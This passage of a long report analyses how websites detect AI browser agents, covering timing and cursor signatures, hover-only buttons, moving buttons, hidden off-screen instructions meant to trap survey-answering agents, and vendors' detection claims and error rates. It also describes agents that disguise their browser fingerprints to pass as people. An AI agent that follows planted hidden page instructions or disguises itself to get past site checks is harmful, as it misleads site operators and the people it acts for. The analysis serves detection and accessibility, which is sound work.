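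More recent figures are generally lower, although they come from different devices and tasks. *GUI-JEPA* (2026) cites a test on real phones in which agents using small models, with around 8 billion parameters, averaged 2.6 to 10.6 seconds per step. It also cites V-Droid, a phone agent that chose an action in 0.7 seconds but took 4.3 seconds to complete the whole step. Most of the extra time was spent on a separate call to GPT-4 to update the agent's memory. Someone reading a site's or app's logs would see only the 4.3 seconds and might conclude that the agent was slow to decide.

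DOM-based agents also pause between actions, sometimes for much longer, so a long pause isn't evidence that an agent works from screenshots. *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents* (2026) timed agents that read a page's HTML on WorkArena, a set of office tasks. Inference took 47.3 seconds per step with the full HTML and 11.7 seconds with a shortened version. One agent that used a language model to shorten the HTML took 210.5 seconds per step, including 186 seconds for the shortening.

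### The pause-think-act hypothesis

Before they ran their detector, Choudhary and colleagues expected timing to expose agents. Their hypothesis was that an agent pauses while the model processes the page, thinks while it generates a plan, and then acts in a burst. Gaps inside a burst should be under a second and gaps during inference over a second. They designed four features to capture this:

- Gap variance measures how much the times between actions vary.
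- Bimodality is the share of gaps longer than one second.
- Burst ratio is the share of gaps shorter than one second.
- Time to first action is the delay between the first recorded event of any kind and the first action.

These four features added very little. When the team removed features one at a time, removing any of these four didn't lower the average F1 across people, bots and agents. In the hardest test, the team also replaced the agent's pauses with human-like gaps with a median of about 0.4 seconds, and the detector still caught all 524 sessions.

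For this agent, the event data mattered far more than the model's thinking time. The result is weaker evidence against timing in general, because the four features tested the hypothesis poorly.

Despite its name, bimodality doesn't measure whether a distribution has two peaks. In the example, the agent that returns one action per call scores 1.0, the maximum, although all its gaps are identical, while the agent with two clear peaks scores 0.2. Burst ratio equals one minus bimodality unless a gap is exactly one second, so one of the two features is redundant. With Google's sample code, every gap would be longer than a second, so the features couldn't distinguish a batch of three actions from three separate calls.

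The features also count every key press as an action. An agent that types a 50-character reply in a single call has 49 short gaps before its next pause, so it would get a high burst ratio without batching its actions. A person who types a reply and then stops to read would also get a high ratio. In the human CAPTCHA recordings, someone who clicks only once or twice produces too few gaps to measure, so the study leaves the timing features blank for those sessions.

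A fairer test would group key presses into single actions, give people and agents the same tasks, and compare the whole distribution of pauses between actions. Nobody has published such a test for websites. Timing is more clearly useful for identifying which model an agent uses, as Lugoloobi and colleagues found.

### Where timing misleads

People also act in bursts and pause for long periods. Someone reading a 200-word product description at normal speed takes no action on the page for most of a minute. Someone copying details from a passport types a few characters, looks down, and types a few more. Both patterns resemble an agent's burst of actions followed by a pause for inference, and the pause lengths fall within the range of the agents above.

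People can also produce regular gaps between actions. Some people with motor disabilities use switch scanning, in which a highlight moves from one item to the next at a fixed rate and the user presses a switch when it reaches the right one. The scan rate limits when they can act, so a detector that treats regular timing as a sign of automation could flag them.

An agent's own speed also varies. A busy provider, a slow connection or a higher reasoning setting can lengthen every pause, and developers may choose a higher setting without meaning to. OpenAI's JavaScript sample for code execution sets the reasoning effort to low, while the Python sample for the same model leaves it at the default. Agents built from the two samples could therefore pause for different lengths of time on the same page.

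The pauses between actions may change during a visit. The model processes earlier steps along with the latest screenshot, and each screenshot adds roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens to the prompt, according to Anthropic. Caching limits the slowdown as the prompt grows, because the provider can reuse its work on the older part. But if the harness deletes old screenshots to save space, the cache no longer matches and the next call has more to process. A site might then record one unusually long pause in the middle of a steady visit, for a reason unrelated to the page.

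A threshold such as "more than five seconds between clicks" would flag many people who are reading and miss the faster agents. Timing worked well in Kang and colleagues' own test, but they expect it to shift with the task, the network and the version of the agent. A pause is more useful alongside other evidence, such as how the pointer moves next. A six-second pause is weak evidence of an agent if the pointer then moves smoothly to a button, but stronger evidence if it jumps there.

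## Page elements that test for an agent

A pause or a cursor jump is hard to interpret without knowing what the visitor was responding to. A site can get around this by changing the page and recording what the visitor does next. If a new field appears and the visitor starts filling it in six seconds later, the delay at least has a known starting point.

These tests depend on how a visitor perceives the page. A person can watch the screen continuously, while an agent works from either still images or the page's code. A test that catches one kind of agent can easily miss the other.

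### A button that appears only on hover

Kang and colleagues built their test site around five scenarios of this kind, as part of a recording system they call MARK.

| Scenario | What the page does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Shows two identical forms, only one of which works, and a third with an icon for a button | Whether the visitor can tell a working button from a dummy |
| Argument | Puts a button at the bottom of a scrolling panel, which brings up a counterargument | Whether the visitor keeps track of what came before |
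| Hover | Shows a button only while the pointer is over its panel | Whether the visitor finds the button with the pointer or in the code |
| Quiz | Gives the answer buttons IDs that don't match their visible text | Whether the visitor goes by the screen or the code |
| Delay | Shows a confirmation 1.5 to 3 seconds after a click | Whether the visitor waits for feedback |

In the hover scenario, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button. AutoGen works from the accessibility tree and Browser Use from the DOM, while the four agents that didn't click it are primarily vision-based. The model probably doesn't explain the difference, because Skyvern ran on the same model as AutoGen and Browser Use and didn't click it.

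A screenshot of the panel shows the button only if the pointer is already over the panel. An agent that reads the page's structure may find the button from the start, depending on how the page hides it. A fully transparent button normally stays in the accessibility tree and can still receive clicks. If the page removes the button from the layout, the button also disappears from the tree, although it remains in the HTML. The same test could therefore detect AutoGen on some sites but not others.

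A click alone is weak evidence of an agent, because people can find the button too. The time between the button's appearance and the click would be better evidence. A person needs perhaps a fifth of a second, and usually longer, to notice a new button and press it. An agent that already has the button's position can move the pointer there, revealing the button, and click within a few milliseconds. MARK logs when hovering reveals the button, so its recordings should allow this comparison.

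The only evidence from screenshot-driven agents is that they did nothing. People sometimes reveal a hidden button by accident as the pointer crosses the panel, which is less likely when the pointer jumps. But Kang and colleagues' prompt told the agents to perform one short, natural interaction per page and to move on to the next page if they were unsure, so leaving a panel with no visible button was a sensible way to follow it.

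Kang and colleagues don't report which answers the agents chose in the quiz. Suppose the question is which animal barks, and the button that reads "Dog" has the ID "cat". A purely screenshot-driven agent never receives the ID, so it should choose correctly. A DOM-based agent may receive both the ID and the text, but a current model would probably rely on the text. The mismatch might therefore detect little besides simple scripts that look for a particular ID.

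### Why the delayed page shows so little

Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern left no record on the page with the late confirmation. Whether they would have waited for it is unknown, because there is no recorded click on the button that triggers it.

An earlier version of the paper tested older models. In it, Kang and colleagues suggested that some agents plan the whole list of addresses before they start, which makes the last one, the delayed page, the easiest to drop. OpenAI's agent wasn't among those that missed the page in that version, so the behavior may change with the model or the product.

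It's also possible that some agents did open the page. MARK's recorder keeps events in the browser's memory and sends them when the visitor leaves the page or hides the tab, or once there are more than 5,000 events. On the first six pages, moving to the next page sends the events. On the last page, they may not leave the browser until it closes, and a harness that shuts it down abruptly could lose them. The human participants had instructions to close the tab when they finished, which normally gives the browser time to send the events.

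The earlier version's table of request headers hints that this happened. It appears to count 210 page loads each for Claude and Gemini over 30 runs, or exactly seven per run. An agent could also reach that total by skipping one page and loading another twice, but opening all seven pages is the simpler explanation. If the agents did open all seven, the page-visit features in the behavioral classifier partly reflect how each agent's browser shut down.

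Even a complete recording would be a poor test of whether agents wait, because the prompt told them to go to the next address immediately after any meaningful interaction. An agent that left before the confirmation appeared would only have been following that instruction.

A better test would let the visitor continue only after the confirmation appears. In the earlier example of a screenshot cycle, the harness takes its screenshot a little over a second after the click, before the confirmation can appear. The screenshot shows no change, so the model may click again. The second click would arrive about five seconds after the first, when the confirmation has been on the screen for at least two seconds. Impatient people also click twice, but usually while they are still waiting. A visitor who clicks again well after the confirmation has appeared is more likely to be working from an old image,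 although a person might also miss a confirmation outside the part of the screen they are looking at.

### Forms that reveal new fields

AgentShield, a defense that Ali, Karim and colleagues presented in October 2026, uses forms that change as the visitor fills them in. According to *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026), these forms make it possible to measure how much the pointer moves, how long keys stay down, and how long the visitor takes to react when a new field appears.

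A form that reveals each field only after the visitor completes the previous one keeps a screenshot-driven agent from filling in several fields in one burst. The agent doesn't have the next field's coordinates until that field appears, so it needs another screenshot and another model call. The site can therefore measure a separate reaction time for every field.

A DOM-based agent faces the same delay only if the page creates each field when it's needed. If the page instead hides fields that are already in its code, an agent that sets values directly could fill one in before it appears on the screen, which a person using the visible form couldn't do.

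AgentShield flagged every session from agents with default settings, 78 out of 78 in one group and 61 out of 61 in another. With no misses in 139 sessions, the true miss rate for the same agents on the same forms is probably below about 2%. These totals don't separate screenshot-driven agents from DOM-based ones or show which of the three measurements led to the flags.

Reaction time may have contributed less to detection than the design suggests. According to Nilforushan and colleagues, people took 4.72 seconds on average to react to a new field. Screenshot-driven agents can easily be faster or slower than that, and one with the five-second cycle from the earlier example would be almost impossible to distinguish from a person by its average reaction time. Pointer movement and key-hold time separate many unmodified agents from people on ordinary pages, so AgentShield might have flagged most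 of these sessions without revealing any fields.

The human sample is the study's weakest part. It has only 11 sessions, all by six of the paper's authors, who knew what the forms were for. Even if the detector flagged none of the 11 and the sessions were independent, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 24% at 95% confidence. Counting the six people instead, since some must have contributed more than one session, raises that limit to 39%. AgentShield's false alarm rate may be much lower, but the sample is too small to show that.

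The study also included agents prompted to imitate people, and left fully custom agents to future work.

### Changes between screenshots

The bot-detection company WebDecoy promotes the idea that an agent can't see what changes between screenshots. This is true of a purely screenshot-driven agent, because a message that appears and disappears between two captures is in neither image.

An agent's chance of missing a message depends on the length of its cycle. If it takes one screenshot every five seconds, a message shown for one second at a random moment has a 20% chance of being captured. Missing the message produces no input event, so the site would have to request something that depends on it, such as a word from the message. People who were looking down at the keyboard would also fail this test.

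A button that moves is a more practical test, because a stale screenshot then leads to a click in the wrong place. Using the earlier figures again:

| Time after the last action | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1.4 seconds | The harness finishes capturing the screen |
| 2.5 seconds | The page moves the button 80 pixels down |
| 5.0 seconds | The agent clicks where the button used to be |

The site can't tell when the harness captures the screen, so it has to guess when to move the button. If it picks a random moment in the cycle, the chance that the move comes too late for the screenshot is:

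chance = (transfer + inference) ÷ gap = (0.2 + 3.4) ÷ 5.0 = 72%

A faster model leaves less time for this. If inference took one second and nothing else changed, the gap would be 2.6 seconds and the chance would fall to 46%.

People also click where a button used to be, for example when a late-loading advertisement takes its place, but normally only within a fraction of a second of the move, because after that they can see the new position. The agent in the example clicks 2.5 seconds after the move. A site would therefore do best to measure how out of date the visitor's view of the page was and ignore misses that come right after the change.

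Unlike most of the other signatures, this test could point to a screenshot-driven agent in particular. An agent that clicks by element reference would still find the button after it moves, because its harness looks up the button's position at the time of the click.

This mechanism has not been measured, because none of the controlled studies moved a button while an agent was deciding what to do. Nilforushan and colleagues suggest a similar test as future work. They note that agents observe a page, plan, and then act on a fixed target, so subtle changes during an action may expose the delay. They add that false positives under network lag and assistive input must stay low.

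That condition may be difficult to meet. On a slow remote desktop, a person also works from an old image. With voice control, choosing a grid square and saying its number can easily take two seconds. If the button moves in the meantime, the software clicks the old position, just as an agent's harness would. Moving a button also makes the page at least slightly worse for everyone else.

### The cost to keyboard and screen-reader users

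Hidden instructions have the clearest accessibility problem. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends them for catching AI agents that answer online surveys. One example places an instruction to mention a favorite ice cream flavor too far left on the page to be visible. A participant who mentions ice cream in an unrelated answer has probably read the page's code.

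Web developers use the same off-screen placement to give extra text to people with screen readers. A blind participant would probably hear the instruction, follow it, and be mistaken for an AI agent. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* warns that Safari's Reader mode and some browser extensions can also reveal hidden text to people. It advises making the text impossible to select so nobody copies it by accident, but this wouldn't stop a screen reader from reading it aloud.

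A developer can mark the text so that screen readers ignore it. The browser then leaves it out of the accessibility tree, which protects blind visitors but means the test misses agents that work from the tree, such as AutoGen. An agent that reads the full HTML could still follow the instruction. A purely screenshot-driven agent passes either way, because the instruction never appears in a screenshot.

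A site that shows a necessary button only on hover may lock out a different group, people who navigate by keyboard or use a phone, because they don't hover. Also showing the button when it receives keyboard focus solves the problem for most keyboard users. But visitors can then reach the button without moving a pointer, so the site can't treat a click without hovering as suspicious.

Forms that reveal fields can work well with a screen reader if the page announces each new field and puts it next in the reading order. Reaction times would still differ, because a screen-reader user may have to listen to the label and some instructions before typing, and a person using a screen magnifier may not notice a field that appears outside the enlarged area. Tests by six researchers on their own form provide no basis for setting a time limit for either group.

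The safest tests are those a visitor can fail without losing anything. A keyboard user who misses an optional button that appears on hover loses very little if the rest of the page works without it. The site could then treat a suspicious response as a reason to check other evidence rather than to block the visitor.

### When agents observe the page differently

These tests can also stop working without anyone trying to evade them. Claude missed the hover button when it used Anthropic's screenshot tool. With Anthropic's browser tool, which also supplies the accessibility tree, it might receive the button's name and reference before moving the pointer. Claude could then find a button that the site expected it to miss.

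The hidden instruction can fail in a similar way. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* notes that most advanced systems already filter content, which can keep an agent from filling in fields with suspicious styling. An agent that reads the page's code can also compare the code with a screenshot and ignore whatever appears only in the code.

The moving-button test depends on a long delay between the agent's observation of the page and its click. A harness that rechecked the button's position just before clicking would cut that delay to a few milliseconds, and developers already have a reason to add this check because buttons move on real pages too. Continuous screen sampling, which one research interface already uses, would also let an agent catch brief messages. However, an agent with continuous sampling could still click an old position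 unless the harness could cancel or correct an action the model had already chosen.

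## What bot-detection companies claim, and on what evidence

Bot-detection companies have claimed since early 2025 that they can recognize AI agents. Their early evidence mostly concerned network addresses and browser versions, but by 2026 they relied more on behavior. Some of the patterns they describe match the controlled studies, and others contradict them. The companies seldom publish how often their products misclassify people as agents, so even a high detection rate is hard to judge.

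### Stytch and HUMAN Security

About three weeks after OpenAI released Operator, the login-software company Stytch published an early comparison of how agents look to a website. McGinley-Stempel (2025), in *Detecting AI agent use & abuse*, covered Operator and Claude's computer use, both screenshot-driven, along with Open Operator, a tool from the browser-hosting company Browserbase. Nearly all the evidence concerned networks and browsers:

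| | Operator | Claude computer use | Open Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported browser | Chrome 130 on Linux | Firefox 128 on Ubuntu | Chrome 124 on a Mac |
| Network | Microsoft data center | Depends on where the developer runs it | Amazon data center |
| Address and user agent | Stable | Stable | Change often |
| Stytch's rating | Easy to detect | Harder | Moderate |

Operator was easy to spot because its traffic came from a known data center and its user agent (the label a browser sends to describe itself) stayed the same. Open Operator sometimes claimed a different Chrome version from the one it was running. Stytch looks for such mismatches with a model trained on every past browser release it could find. According to McGinley-Stempel, Claude's Firefox also lacked certain characteristics of a real user's Firefox, but the article doesn't name them. Anthropic's reference set-up includes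 a genuine Firefox, so the difference may have come from the bare Linux container it runs in.

Stytch also sent the agents to eight large consumer sites. Only YouTube and Reddit consistently blocked this kind of traffic, though Reddit let Claude through when it ran on a local machine. McGinley-Stempel suspects that LinkedIn and X couldn't identify the agents, since both companies dislike scraping. That is a reasonable guess, but the two sites may have detected the agents and let them in.

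McGinley-Stempel wrote that agents simulate mouse movements and browse at human speed, but included no pointer or timing data. Wang and colleagues later found no simulated mouse movement in any of the seven agents they studied. Below the article, Stytch advertises 99.99% bot detection but describes no test to support the figure.

HUMAN Security's *AI Agent Detection* (2026) includes pointer data. The company asked ChatGPT agent, which is screenshot-driven, to click five randomly placed boxes, and gave a person the same task. The agent's trace consists of perfectly straight lines, while the person's is much messier. The post is dated February 2026, but a version was online by October 2025, so some of the data may be older than the date suggests.

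The coordinates published with the chart suggest that the agent's cursor jumped between positions rather than moving in straight lines. The list has 24 entries but only five different positions, presumably one for each box, and nothing in between. The chart seems to have joined the clicks with lines. Three of the positions appear four times each, which would fit one mousemove, mousedown, mouseup and click.

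HUMAN Security also points out that the agent's coordinates always fall on quarter pixels, such as 128.75. More specifically, all five horizontal coordinates are multiples of 1.25, and the vertical ones have the same spacing but are all shifted by half a pixel. A site would record these values if the model chose whole pixels in a screenshot 1,024 pixels wide and the harness scaled them up to a screen 1,280 pixels wide, the width that Wang and colleagues recorded for ChatGPT agent. The height of the browser's toolbar could explain the vertical shift. A person's clicks would rarely fall on such a grid five times in a row, so the grid could be a good signature of this one harness. But OpenAI could remove it by changing the screenshot size, probably without knowing that anyone was using it for detection.

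The rest of HUMAN's evidence comes from traces of the agents' software. Genspark, another agent, adds an element named "genspark-float-bar" to every page it opens. Manus's cloud browser contains an extension called Manus Helper, which a page can detect by requesting one of its files. Any developer can repeat these checks, which makes them the best-documented claims in the post. The checks don't measure behavior, though, and they fail once the company behind the agent renames the element or file.

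HUMAN Security also found that every agent it analyzed ran on Selenium, Playwright or Puppeteer, three common automation libraries. Those libraries no longer cover every agent, since Browser Use now has its own CDP interface. The post gives no error rates, and a single person's trace can't show how much human movement varies.

### An outside test of Cloudflare's free controls

Vendors rarely face an independent test. As part of their study of seven agents, Wang and colleagues tested Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of a large share of the world's websites. They used Cloudflare's free plan and turned on both of its controls for AI traffic. AI Crawl Control lets a site block particular AI crawlers and assistants by name, and Block AI Bots is a single switch meant to stop all AI crawlers.

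Six of the seven agents completed their tasks, and only Manus was blocked. Cloudflare lists Manus in its directory of verified bots, so the block probably worked because Manus identifies itself.

Cloudflare's free controls stopped some requests from ClaudeBot and Perplexity-User, which came from Anthropic's and Perplexity's own servers. Claude's extension and Comet kept running in the local browser. The controls also stopped some requests labeled ChatGPT-User, but ChatGPT agent still finished its task.

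Wang and colleagues contrast this with their own classifier, which detected all seven agents. The comparison is rather unfair to Cloudflare, because they had trained the classifier on these seven agents on this website, while the free controls mainly detect AI bots that declare themselves. The trial shows that a small site on the free plan in early 2026 had almost no protection against undeclared agents. It didn't cover Cloudflare's paid bot management, and it took place before the company released Precursor, its behavioral product.

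### Precursor

Cloudflare launched Precursor in July 2026. The company's older product, Turnstile, checks a visitor at one moment, such as login or checkout. In *Introducing Precursor*, Elmore and Wolters argue that modern automation can pass such a short check but has trouble behaving like a person for a whole visit.

Cloudflare adds the Precursor script to a site's pages as they pass through its network. The script listens for pointer movement, keyboard activity, and changes in focus and tab visibility. It records the timing and rhythm of keystrokes but not which keys the visitor pressed. It sends the data to Cloudflare at regular intervals, and Cloudflare uses the results in the visitor's bot score. The record builds up over the session, so refreshing the page doesn't clear it.

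Collecting data for longer should help, since a screenshot-driven agent that clicks 20 times gives the site up to 20 cursor jumps to examine. An agent that buys something in 30 seconds would still leave little to analyze.

Precursor also compares signals with one another. Elmore and Wolters give two examples:

- Pointer activity should agree with how long the page has been visible. A person can't move the mouse over a hidden tab, but software using CDP may be able to send it input.
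- Keyboard events should occur only when a text field has focus. Software that sends keys to the wrong place would break this rule.

Taken literally, the keyboard rule would also flag many people, because scrolling with the space bar or moving between links with Tab produces keyboard events with no text field in focus. Cloudflare presumably allows for this but doesn't explain how in the announcement.

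The argument from human movement rests on three physical limits: mouse movements tend to follow an arc because the wrist pivots, people need time to notice a checkbox before they click it, and even a steady hand trembles slightly. According to Elmore and Wolters, developers who try to imitate people usually add random noise or delays, which don't reproduce these features. They say these bots' cursors follow straight lines or mathematically ideal curves.

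Wrist movement and hand tremor could plausibly show in the cursor's path when someone uses a mouse, but this is less plausible for other visitors. People move their fingers on a trackpad, so the wrist matters less, and a phone leaves no cursor path. Much of a hand's tremor may also be too small to move the cursor by a whole pixel. Checking for a delay before a checkbox is clicked would catch a fast script, but a screenshot-driven agent also pauses because of inference latency, often for longer than a person does.

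Cloudflare's illustration shows a mouse-automation library, not an AI agent. The library's cursor moves in straight lines at constant speed and keeps returning to the same starting point, whereas the agents in the controlled studies mostly left no cursor path to analyze. Precursor might still catch those agents easily, since a missing path is simpler to detect than a fake one, but the announcement gives no example. The movement analysis matters more for agents whose developers have added artificial cursor paths.

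A few weeks after the launch, Lee and Elmore reported in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that Precursor had run 206 million evaluations in 24 hours across 73,438 zones (roughly equivalent to websites), or about 2,800 per zone. These figures measure use, and neither post gives a detection rate or a false alarm rate. Some of the sites may not have been acting on the results, because Cloudflare offers a Monitor mode that collects signals without changing the bot score. In Armed mode, the signals can affect both the score and whether a visitor has to pass another check.

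Lee and Elmore also found that behavior often shifted from human to agentic and back within one session. This would be important if correct, because the controlled studies included no mixed visits. But Cloudflare had no independent record of who was controlling each session, so it relied on its own detector's classifications to identify the shifts. If a person read, tabbed through a form and then picked up the mouse again, the detector could misclassify this as a switch to an agent and back.

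InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Precursor Detects Bots and AI Agents Through Continuous Behavioral Analysis* reports that some developers welcomed a move away from CAPTCHAs. Others objected to continuous monitoring and to Cloudflare's growing power to decide who counts as a bot. The article also names behavioral bot-detection products from Google and Amazon, so sites have alternatives.

### Lists of telltale patterns

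In August 2026, cside, a company that monitors scripts running in visitors' browsers, published a guide to recognizing Claude's screenshot-driven tool. cside's *How to Detect Anthropic Computer Use on Your Website* (2026) lists six patterns but includes no recordings or measurements. They vary a good deal in how well they fit the evidence from elsewhere:

| Pattern in cside's guide | How well it fits |
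|---|---|
| The cursor follows scripted arcs between targets | Poorly; unmodified agents usually leave no path |
| Typing has an even rhythm and no corrections | Well for agents that press keys, but many paste or set values |
| The visitor finishes quickly and without errors | Unevenly; Skyvern took up to ten minutes to book a flight |
| Fields follow the order of the page's code | Poorly, because the Tab key normally follows the same order |
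| The visitor doesn't explore | Partly; people on an errand don't explore much either |
| Different users share one device fingerprint | Plausibly for cloud browsers, but not for an agent on the user's own machine |

cside considers two or three of these patterns together, sustained over a session, to be a strong classification. Consider a customer who reorders the same coffee every month. The customer goes straight to the product, lets the browser fill in the address and checks out within a minute. That visit is quick, free of errors, in field order and without exploration, so it matches three patterns and perhaps more.

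The guide also suggests looking for forms completed in less than a second. Autofill and software that sets every field at once could both be that fast. A screenshot-driven agent usually needs at least one model call partway through a form, so this check would miss most of the visits the guide is about.

cside describes the agent's network traffic as indistinguishable from a person's. That may hold when Claude runs on a customer's own connection, but a copy in a data center has a data center's address, as Stytch had already pointed out. The company's own posts also disagree about cursors. Two months earlier, cside's *Catching bots that don't want to be caught* (2026) described advanced automation, including agents run by language models, as moving the pointer the way a person does. The two posts may refer to different software, since the earlier one concerns traffic that tries to hide, but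 a developer who read only the August guide would be looking for arcs.

WebDecoy says that timing and cursor patterns are signs of an agent, and it also promotes tests based on changes between screenshots. The controlled studies support the claim about cursor patterns much better than the claim about timing.

Akamai, another large network and security company, discusses its errors more openly. It trained a transformer, the type of model behind most language models, on short sequences of mouse events. The researchers compare these events to words, because a reader can learn more about a writer from a few words in order than from a single word. The model learns how the events in a sequence relate to each other, so it doesn't need a long recording, which an agent rarely provides.

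Akamai describes a typical agent session as a handful of direct movements and clicks, often with two to three seconds between mouse events. The people it wrongly flagged tended to open a page, click one link and leave. The researchers expect the classifier to improve if given the average and standard deviation of the gaps between events. It might, but a person who reads a headline for three seconds before clicking leaves the same gap as an agent, and a single gap has no useful standard deviation.

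### Companies testing their rivals

Resemble AI, best known for detecting synthetic audio and video, released an agent detector called RAD-S1 on 29 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, reports that in the company's own test, six widely used bot-detection tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of agents built to hide their automation, while RAD-S1 caught at least 98.8%. Resemble AI repeats the 98.8% figure on its product page.

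The company named the six tools and broke the results down by evasion technique. According to Rijo, it didn't publish the sample size, the list of agents or how often RAD-S1 mistakes a person for an agent. Readers therefore can't tell how many of the agents were screenshot-driven, or whether RAD-S1 reached 98.8% while also flagging far too many human visitors.

Readers can't infer the sample size from "at least 98.8%." A detector that caught all of about 250 agent sessions would have a lower bound of 98.8% at 95% confidence, but so could one that missed a few sessions in a much larger sample. The company could also have meant its lowest detection rate for any evasion technique.

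It's also unclear what "disguised" covers. In an interview, *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human* (Zorz, 2026), Resemble AI's chief executive, Zohaib Ahmed, sorted agents into three groups. Declared agents identify themselves. Undeclared agents don't, but leave the usual traces of automation tools. Disguised agents change their identity or browser fingerprint to resemble an ordinary visitor. An agent that does this can still jump the cursor from button to button. If the test agents disguised their browsers but not their cursor movements, the result would be much less surprising, because they would have been easier for a behavioral detector to catch.

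RAD-S1 doesn't rely on behavior alone. Along with pointer movement, clicks, scrolling, touch and typing, Rijo lists request headers, automation flags, time zone, screen size and the graphics renderer among its inputs. The published result doesn't show how much each input contributed. Resemble AI also chose agents that hide their automation, which tools that look for signs of automation should be worst at detecting. The six rivals might do considerably better on the undeclared agents that most sites get.

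Other vendors have published similar comparisons. In July 2026, cside reported in *Best AI Agent Detection Tools for Web Applications* that traditional tools missed AI agents in 81 of 100 controlled scenarios. If the scenarios were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would be roughly 72% to 88%. The choice of scenarios probably affects the result more than chance does, and cside has an interest in that choice.

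Roundtable's *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents* describes a test in which each visitor entered a name, clicked a star rating and wrote a review of at least 50 characters. Traditional scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents each made up a third of the bots. A product that caught every script and automation tool but no agents would still detect 67% of the bots, so only the separate results for agents show how well a product detects them.

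DataDome, another bot-detection company, tests websites instead of rival products. *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers DataDome's September 2026 report. The headline result shows that many sites have weak defenses, but not whether agents are hard to recognize, because a site with no detector will fail every test.

### What companies report from live traffic

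Companies that protect real sites see far more agents than laboratory researchers do, but they don't know for certain which visits are agents. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports figures from the fraud-prevention company Arkose Labs for banking, gaming, technology and travel sites from July to September 2026. Arkose found that 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions carried no verified identity.

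Arkose had to recognize these agents without a verified identity, so the figure leaves out agents that passed as people. Those agents presumably had no verified identity either, so the true share of unverified agents may be higher. A site that admitted only verified agents would turn away nearly all the legitimate ones in Arkose's data.

Most of the agents seem to have been harmless. Lagonsin reports that Arkose classified 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions from known bots. Arkose's system rated 96.8% of sessions from an agent called Instinct as medium or high risk because the agent used techniques common among attackers, but Arkose linked none of those sessions to an attack. A detector can therefore correctly identify a visitor as automated without giving the site a good reason to block it.

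Arkose Labs said in an earlier announcement that 74% of adversarial sessions fake browser values and 69% fake a Mac. The company uses these figures to argue for analyzing devices and behavior, but they support device checks more directly, because detecting a fake Mac doesn't require pointer data.

*Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, November 2026) describes findings from Cequence, which protects sites and apps from automated abuse. During one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits that claimed to come from a popular AI agent. Every visit went to the sign-in page and produced errors. Attackers were using the agent's name while trying stolen passwords. They made about one and a half times as many visits as all the genuine agents that Cequence counted across five industries that week.

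The same report describes a real agent passing as a desktop browser on a telecom company's site. Its traffic appeared in September, the day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent, and grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, passed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. The speed of its switch to a new browser version exposed it. The company's customers took about two weeks to switch, while the share of the agent's traffic on the new version went from almost none to around 98% in 48 hours, as would happen if one operator updated a large group of cloud browsers.

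That signal doesn't depend on how the agent perceives the page or moves the cursor, so a site could find it even if every session's cursor path looked perfectly human. But it works only on a large group of visits that the site has already linked together, and only around a browser update. The site would also miss agents running in customers' own browsers, because those browsers update along with everyone else's.

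Pogorelec reports another Cequence result, in which behavioral analysis blocked 3.51 million unauthorized login attempts at one global brand in 31 days. About 82% of that traffic had scored too low for conventional bot detection to stop it. "Behavioral" here seems to refer to what a session does rather than how the pointer moves, since Cequence advises looking for patterns such as visiting only the sign-in page and failing every time. A site can get that information from its server logs.

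The field reports have pushed vendors towards managing agents as well as blocking them. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (November 2026) presents tools that let site owners see personal agents and control their access. Cequence recommends reserving extra checks for payments and account changes. In its sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% only read pages or compared products, so most visits would not trigger those checks.

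### Why the false alarm rate matters

Suppose a shop gets 100,000 visits, 1,000 from agents and 99,000 from people. Its detector has 99% recall, so it flags 990 of the agents. If its false positive rate, the share of people it wrongly flags, is 1%, it also flags 990 people. Half of its flags are then wrong, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise 99% detection.

Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% reduces the number of people flagged to 99. The outcome also depends on how common agents are:

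| Agents in 100,000 visits | False positive rate | Agents flagged | People flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 990 | 99 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |

A detector that works well on a ticket site full of agents could be a nuisance on a small shop's site, even if its error rates are the same on both.

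The example also shows why Resemble AI's comparison can't settle which product is better. The company didn't report how often RAD-S1 flags people, so the calculation here uses invented rates of 1% of people for RAD-S1 and zero for the best rival, which caught 14.8% of the disguised agents. On this shop's site, with 1,000 disguised agents, the rival would flag 148 agents and no people, while RAD-S1 would flag 988 agents and 990 people. A shop that blocks visitors automatically might well prefer the rival, while one that only wants to count its agents could use RAD-S1 and correct for the false alarms.

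Checking repeatedly during a visit can raise the chance of a false alarm. If a detector has a 0.1% chance of flagging a person at each check and makes 20 independent checks, it has about a 2% chance of flagging that person at least once. At that rate, it would flag nearly 2,000 of the shop's human visitors. Real checks on the same person aren't independent, and a product can combine them into one score, so the increase should be smaller. Vendors still need to give their error rates for whole visits rather than single checks.

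With an average of 0.1%, the detector could still flag a small group, such as people who use voice control, on nearly every visit.

A company would need about 3,000 independent visits by people, with no false alarms, to show with 95% confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of people. Large vendors handle that many visits in seconds, but they would also need to know that each visitor was a person. A controlled test with recruited participants would therefore be better evidence than another large count from live traffic.

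## How durable the signatures are

A behavioral signature lasts only as long as its cause. Some signatures come from a product's settings, which a developer can change quickly. Others come from the software that delivers the input, or from the cycle of looking at a screenshot and then acting. Ordinary product development can alter all of them, even if nobody is trying to hide an agent.

### What causes each signature

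| Cause | Signatures | Ordinary changes that could alter them |
|---|---|---|
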